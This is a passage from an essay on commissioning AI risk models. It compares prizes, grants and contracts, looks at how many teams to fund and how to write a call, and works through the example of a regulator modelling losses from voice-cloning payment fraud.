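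Jackson and colleagues favour keeping several risk models of the same problem and considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to combine the results. Participants were wary of copying the panel too closely because, they said, governments had pressed it towards cautious conclusions and its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates.

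Participants also thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover a few scenarios out of many. Suppose a set of scenarios adds up to $300 million in losses a year, but the true total is $500 million. A regulator with a limit of $400 million would wrongly approve the system, even if every scenario had passed its tests.

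## Designing a call: payment, entrants and specification

A commissioner has usually paid for most of the work on a risk model before it can test the model. It can influence quality more cheaply beforehand by choosing how to pay, how many teams to involve and what to ask them to deliver.

### What a prize has to cost

Suppose a risk model costs $150,000 to build and ten equally able teams are considering whether to compete for a single prize. They gain nothing else from taking part. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so a team covers its cost on average only if

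prize ≥ 10 × $150,000 = $1.5 million.

Three grants that cover the full cost come to $450,000. If each team has a 30% chance of producing a usable model, and their chances are independent, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.7³ = 66% with three teams, and 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% with ten.

The prize costs more than three times as much because it pays for more teams. Ten grants would also cost $1.5 million, and a prize open to only three teams could be as low as $450,000. If entrants break even on average, the commissioner covers every team's costs either way, including the losers'. It can therefore choose the number of teams separately from the form of payment.

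Each additional team raises the chance of success by less than the one before. The fourth raises it by 10 percentage points, and the tenth by only 1.2. At $150,000 per team, the fourth is worth paying for if a usable model is worth about $1.5 million to the commissioner, and the tenth only if it is worth more than $12 million.

Assuming that teams succeed or fail independently overstates the benefit of funding many of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the necessary data do not exist, in which case every team fails. If each team's overall chance of success is still 30%, three teams now give a 60% chance of a usable model and ten give 79%. A commissioner that secured the data first would have a 76% chance with only three teams. Funding seven fewer teams would also leave it $1.05 million to spend on obtaining the data.

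A prize can be much smaller if the entrants have already done most of the work. Ten teams that each had $15,000 of work left would need a prize of only $150,000. This may be why the actuaries' small prize fund of 1992 drew so many papers. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, report that InnoCentive, a company that runs contests on other firms' research problems, typically offered $10,000 to $50,000. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, put the usual number of participants at about 250, so the average participant could expect no more than $200, too little for most people to start a long project.

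A small prize therefore favours methods that already exist. If two teams each have $15,000 of work left, a $150,000 prize gives each of them an expected $75,000. A third team starting from nothing would have to spend $150,000 for an expected $50,000, so it would probably stay out. The commissioner gets a bargain if one of the two existing methods suits its question, but otherwise it is likely to receive an old model repackaged to look relevant.

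### Who knows the value and the cost

The calculation above assumes the commissioner knows what a model costs to build. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts as ways to pay for inventions. According to the online summary *Prizes vs Patents*, the best choice depends on what the buyer knows. A buyer needs to know an invention's value to set a prize, and its likely cost to write a contract. A patent requires neither, because customers decide what the invention is worth, but the owner can charge a monopoly price. Under Wright's assumptions, none of the three gives an ideal result.

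Selling access to a risk model, as commercial catastrophe modellers do, is the nearest equivalent to patenting it. Insurers' willingness to pay then shows what the model is worth to them. However, a regulator in a poor country might not be able to afford access, and outside critics might never see the calculation.

Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011) argue in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* that the riskier the research, the more of the cost the buyer should share, either by paying in advance or by committing itself to a payment. In their framework, prizes work best when the buyer can specify what it needs but not how to achieve it. A prize would therefore suit an insurer that wants the probability of a $50 million fraud loss. A foundation that wants to know which AI catastrophes to worry about can't yet specify what it needs, so it would do better to pay researchers to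 explore.

Their advice on risk also explains why equal expected payments don't attract equally able teams. A university department might be able to lose $150,000 nine times out of ten, but a group of three researchers would close after the first loss. The teams in the example would therefore be the ten that could afford to lose, rather than the ten most able.

Grants have a different weakness, which is that they subsidise the inputs to research and may pay the researcher whatever the result, while prizes reward the output (Rietzke 2015, *Push or Pull?*). A modeller who finds a suspicious figure in a police report can spend a week tracing it or leave it in. The funder can't observe that choice, but a competitor for a prize has a reason to trace the figure if judges are likely to notice an error.

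Contracts don't easily solve this problem. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, notes that contracting for research is often infeasible because the buyer can't observe the effort and a court can't verify the result. A contest with a fixed prize can avoid a dispute over quality, because a sponsor that must pay the same sum to somebody gains nothing by claiming that the best entry is poor. The actuaries' committee gave up this advantage in 1992 by reserving the right to award no prize. That clause protected it from having to reward bad papers, but entrants had to trust its judgement.

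Entrants also have to trust that they will be paid. The Future Fund's bankruptcy is an extreme example, but even a solvent sponsor may be tempted to pay less once researchers have done the work. *Prizes vs Patents* describes a legally binding alternative. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise a pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. Manufacturers that agreed to supply it at no more than $3.50 a dose received a share of the money. The scheme helped deliver vaccines to more than 150 million children, but the vaccines were already in late development, and nobody knows what would have happened without the scheme.

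Insurers could make a similar pledge for a risk model. If 20 of them each promised $10,000 a year for three years to the team whose model passed an agreed review, that team could receive $600,000, but would lose the later payments if it stopped updating the model. As with the vaccine, this would probably work best for a method that already existed and needed money to become a product.

Maurer and Scotchmer conclude that funding mechanisms can be compared only within specific creative environments. They also note that US federal research has moved from government laboratories mostly to grants. A funder that makes grants every year gives researchers some incentive to do good work, because a team that delivers poor work may not get another grant. An insurer that commissions only one model can't offer that incentive, so it has more reason to tie part of the payment to delivery.

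### How many entrants to admit

Taylor's model gives a reason to limit entry, since each contestant has a smaller chance of winning and puts in less effort as the number of contestants grows. Some later economists recommended admitting only two contestants. Terwiesch and Xu object that this advice neglects the value of variety. A company looking for a new product would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones, and additional entrants make an outstanding idea more likely.

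One version of their model represents research by trial and error. Each entrant pays for a number of independent experiments and submits the best result. With *n* equal entrants, each spends

prize × (*n* − 1) / *n*².

The table applies this formula to a prize of $1.5 million. The last column shows each entrant's expected gain before subtracting the fixed cost of taking part, such as reading the rules and preparing the submission.

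| Entrants | Spending per entrant | Spending by all entrants | Expected gain per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $375,000 | $750,000 | $375,000 |
| 5 | $240,000 | $1,200,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | $135,000 | $1,350,000 | $15,000 |
| 20 | $71,250 | $1,425,000 | $3,750 |

The best result depends on the total number of experiments, so the sponsor gains from every entrant, but most of the gain comes from the first ten. Going from two entrants to ten increases total spending by 80%, while going from ten to twenty increases it by less than 6%. If the fixed cost is $15,000, an eleventh entrant would expect to lose money and so would not enter.

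The table also shows a problem with the $1.5 million prize. Ten teams would break even if each had to spend $150,000, but teams that can choose how much to spend will stop at $135,000. If a model needs the full $150,000 of work to be usable, the sponsor could receive ten that are not quite finished. The sponsor would have to offer $1.67 million to persuade ten teams to spend that much, or $600,000 to persuade two.

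Terwiesch and Xu's case for open entry depends on the sponsor caring mainly about the best entry. If the sponsor cares about the average, restricting entry is better in their model. A regulator that wants to run several risk models side by side and study how their results differ is closer to the second case, because a carelessly built model confuses the comparison. Terwiesch and Xu also assume that the sponsor can rank entries on a single scale. If nobody can tell which estimate of a rare catastrophe is the most accurate, a larger field may only give the judges more chances to pick an entry that is persuasive but wrong.

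Boudreau and colleagues tested these ideas on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems in 75 minutes. The company divided entrants into groups of up to 20, gave the groups the same problems and scored the solutions automatically. Some people registered but did not appear, so the number of competitors varied for reasons that had little to do with the problem. The data cover 9,661 contests on 645 problems between 2001 and 2007.

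On average, each additional competitor lowered the group's mean score by 4.6 points, from a typical level of about 283, but hardly changed the best score. The effect depended on whether a problem drew on one field of knowledge, such as geometry, or several.

| Type of problem | Change in average score per additional competitor | Change in best score per additional competitor |
|---|---|---|
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
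| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower the best score by about 27 points for problems in one field and raise it by about 11 points for problems in several fields. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests the increase could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the difference between the two types of problem than for the increase.

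AI risk modelling draws on several fields, which is a reason to admit more than two or three teams. But a 75-minute contest is weak evidence about six-month projects that need paid staff. Nearly all the groups had 15 to 20 members, so the main results are little help in choosing between three teams and ten. Programmers also competed for public ratings that employers look at, and adding rivals had much the same effect when there was no cash prize.

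Other research suggests that no single rule about the number of entrants suits every contest. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) found that in 755 randomly assigned contests, most participants did worse with more competitors, while the most skilled did better. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* (List, Van Soest and colleagues, 2014) shows that additional rivals raise effort if very good luck is fairly common and lower it if such luck is rare.

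A commissioner can avoid some of this trade-off by reducing the number of teams as the work becomes more expensive. It could first invite anyone to send a two-page idea, since variety is valuable at that stage and entries take little work, and then pay a few teams to build complete models.

### Moving researchers to a new subject

Money may not attract the right people quickly, because most of them are already working on something else. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants on specified topics. He found that persuading a scientist to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money. But the targeted grants also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than offset the extra cost.

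A fraud specialist who has never tested an AI system might need three months to learn how. At $15,000 a month, that would raise the specialist's cost for the $150,000 model to $195,000, and a ten-team prize would have to rise to $1.95 million. The commissioner could instead pair the specialist with an AI evaluator and pay both. They would also need time to coordinate, but each could start with what they already know. Myers's evidence comes from academic biomedicine, where laboratories and careers are built around a topic, so security consultants may change direction more easily.

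Because switching fields takes time, commissioners also have a reason to announce future calls. A researcher who expects only one $50,000 award has little reason to learn a new field. If the commissioner promises similar calls for the next four years, the same three months of learning could lead to several awards.

### Choosing among proposals

Grants require someone to predict which team will succeed. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement between reviewers about the quality of an application. An application's score seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. Most of the applications had been strong enough to win funding, so reviewers might do better at separating good proposals from hopeless ones.

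More reviewers can help if they agree at least a little. Let *r* be the correlation between two reviewers' scores. The correlation between the average scores of two separate panels, each with *k* reviewers, is

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores, *r*, is 0.2, the average scores of two panels of three would have a correlation of 0.43, and those of two panels of ten would have one of 0.71. But if *r* is zero, as Pier and colleagues' results suggest for applications of similar quality, the correlation would still be zero with 100 reviewers on each panel.

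A commissioner should not expect to identify the best proposal in advance. It can use reviewers to remove the weak ones and then fund several of the rest. It can choose between the teams after they have produced something, because a small working model is much better evidence of what a team can do than a promise to build a large one.

### What the call should specify

The official who will use the model should help to write the question. Researchers tend to ask questions they can answer, and a consultant who plans to bid may describe the product they already sell. The official can begin with the decision and work backwards. If a rule would cost $8 million a year and prevent 40% of a certain loss, it is worth having when the loss is above

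$8 million / 0.4 = $20 million a year.

The model then has to show whether the loss is likely to exceed $20 million. A precise count of the criminals might not affect the decision.

A commissioner can test the question before publishing it. Before TopCoder published a problem, its writer and an experienced engineer both tried to solve it within the time limit. For a risk model, an analyst could spend two days filling in the required output with invented numbers and show the result to the official. If the official would make the same choice whether the loss was $5 million or $50 million, the call specifies the wrong output.

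The output format should let the commissioner compare models that work in different ways. For a financial loss, every team could report the average yearly loss and the chance that a year's loss exceeds each of several amounts. Teams should separately report how unsure they are about those figures, so that readers don't mistake disagreement between experts for variation from year to year. The call must also define what counts as a loss, to avoid the kind of misunderstanding that led the seven ammonia assessments to differ.

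Teams should receive the same data and the same simple baseline, such as last year's loss adjusted for its recent trend. The commissioner could also let teams submit an additional estimate based on other data, in case the shared data contain an error.

Taylor's point about courts is a reason to separate the deliverables that can be verified from those that need judgment. Nobody can prove to a judge that an estimate of a future loss is right, but an outside analyst can check whether the code runs, whether it reproduces the reported total, and whether every input has a source. The call should make payment depend on passing these checks. It can let reviewers judge the quality of the reasoning, if the parties agree in advance to accept their decision.

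Requiring code may put off companies that want to sell their model later, but the commissioner doesn't have to own the model to use it. Of the 21 prizes whose terms Brennan and colleagues list, 14 let the winner keep the intellectual property but required a licence, 4 required the winner to transfer it, and 3 required neither. A permanent licence to run and modify the code would be enough for most regulators if it also covered any contractor who takes over the work.

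Losing entries, such as Hayne's and Brown's warnings to the actuaries, are worth publishing too. A commissioner that pays for four models and publishes one hides most of what it has learned about the uncertainty. Some teams may fear embarrassment, so the call should state that publication is a condition of payment, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

The first budget should include money for updates. If a model costs $150,000 to build and needs two $50,000 updates a year, three years of updates cost $300,000, twice as much as the model itself.

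### An illustrative call for a fraud model

Suppose a financial regulator is worried about criminals who use AI to clone a company director's voice and order an employee to make a payment. It is considering a rule making banks delay the first payment to any new account by one day. Given the costs and benefits described above, the regulator wants to know whether losses next year will exceed $20 million, and it has $800,000 to spend on finding out.

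| Stage | Months | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Write the question, collect shared data and build a baseline | 1–3 | $100,000 |
| Invite and review short proposals | 4–5 | $20,000 |
| Give four teams $75,000 each to model the same scenario | 6–11 | $300,000 |
| Pay for an independent review | 12–13 | $80,000 |
| Maintain the chosen model for three years | 14–49 | $300,000 |
| Total | | $800,000 |

The regulator begins by asking banks for anonymous records of payments made on false telephone instructions. This stage could fail if the banks refuse, or if their records don't show whether the voice was cloned. The regulator would then have spent at most $100,000, and could use its remaining money to improve fraud reporting. If it had issued the grants first, it would have spent $300,000 on four teams before discovering the problem.

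With usable data, it publishes the scenario, the output format and the baseline, and invites two-page proposals with a budget. The budgets also help to correct the regulator's own guess about the cost. Suppose 30 teams apply for the four grants, and each grant is worth $15,000 to the winner beyond the cost of the work. An applicant can expect

4/30 × $15,000 = $2,000,

so a proposal that takes more than about $2,000 of staff time isn't worth writing. This is why the regulator should ask for two pages and not twenty. If three reviewers spend two hours on each proposal at $100 an hour, the review costs $18,000.

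The proposal stage fails if the only credible applicants plan to use the same method and interview the same experts, because four such teams would be little better than one. The regulator could fund two of them and spend the other $150,000 on approaching people who had not applied, such as fraud investigators who have never written a grant proposal. It should also reject applicants whose main customers would gain from a high or low answer, or at least publish those applicants' conflicts of interest.

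Each of the four teams receives $50,000 at the start and $25,000 once an outside analyst has run its code and reproduced its results. If each has a 40% chance of producing a usable model, and the chances are independent, the regulator has an 87% chance of getting at least one. The most common failure may be a good academic paper with code that only its author can run. Holding back a third of the money gives each team a reason to do the less interesting work of making its code usable by others.

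Suppose all four deliver, and estimate next year's loss at $18 million, $25 million, $31 million and $90 million. The reviewers discover that the last team counted all the money that victims sent, while the others subtracted what banks later recovered. If banks recover 70%, the fourth estimate becomes

$90 million × 0.3 = $27 million.

Three of the four models now estimate a loss moderately above $20 million, and one estimates a loss slightly below that. If the regulator had hired only the fourth team, it might have adopted a much stricter rule because its call left a word undefined.

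The review budget covers two outside analysts at $25,000 each and $30,000 for challenges between teams. TopCoder let programmers challenge a competitor's solution with a test meant to break it. A successful challenger gained 50 points and an unsuccessful one lost 25, so a challenge was worthwhile only if it had a better than one-in-three chance of succeeding. The regulator could set the same threshold by paying $2,000 for each confirmed error that changes a team's loss estimate by more than 10%, and deducting $1,000 from the challenger's final payment for each false alarm.

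Challenges would not reveal a mistake that all four teams had made, such as relying on bank records that omit frauds companies were too embarrassed to report. The two analysts should therefore spend part of their time checking the shared data and the scenario, which no team has a reason to attack. If the analysts find that no model is usable, the regulator should stop and keep the $300,000 set aside for maintenance. This will be hard for an official who has already spent $500,000 and promised results, so the original call should state the conditions for stopping.

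If a model passes, the regulator offers a maintenance contract at $100,000 a year. The winning team has the advantage of knowing the code, but another contractor could take over if the team tries to charge too much. The contract covers two updates a year, one of them reserved for an unexpected event such as the release of a much better voice-cloning system. Each year, $20,000 of the payment depends on how accurately the contractor forecasts the number of successful frauds.

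Fraud is frequent enough for such a score to be informative. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year and steal $50,000 each time they succeed, a loss of $18 million means 360 successes and a loss of $25 million means 500. Chance alone would typically move either number by about 20, so a year of complete reports could distinguish the two estimates. The reports would not test the model's probability of a single loss above $200 million, or show how much of the fraud would have happened without AI. The regulator should label those parts as untested when it publishes them.

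The maintenance stage could fail because the regulator's budget is cut, the best modeller leaves or criminals switch from telephone calls to a method the scenario doesn't cover. Officials could also ignore a model that is still accurate. To make this less likely, the regulator could use the call for models to name the official responsible for the payment rule, and require that official to publish a page explaining how the estimate affected the decision.
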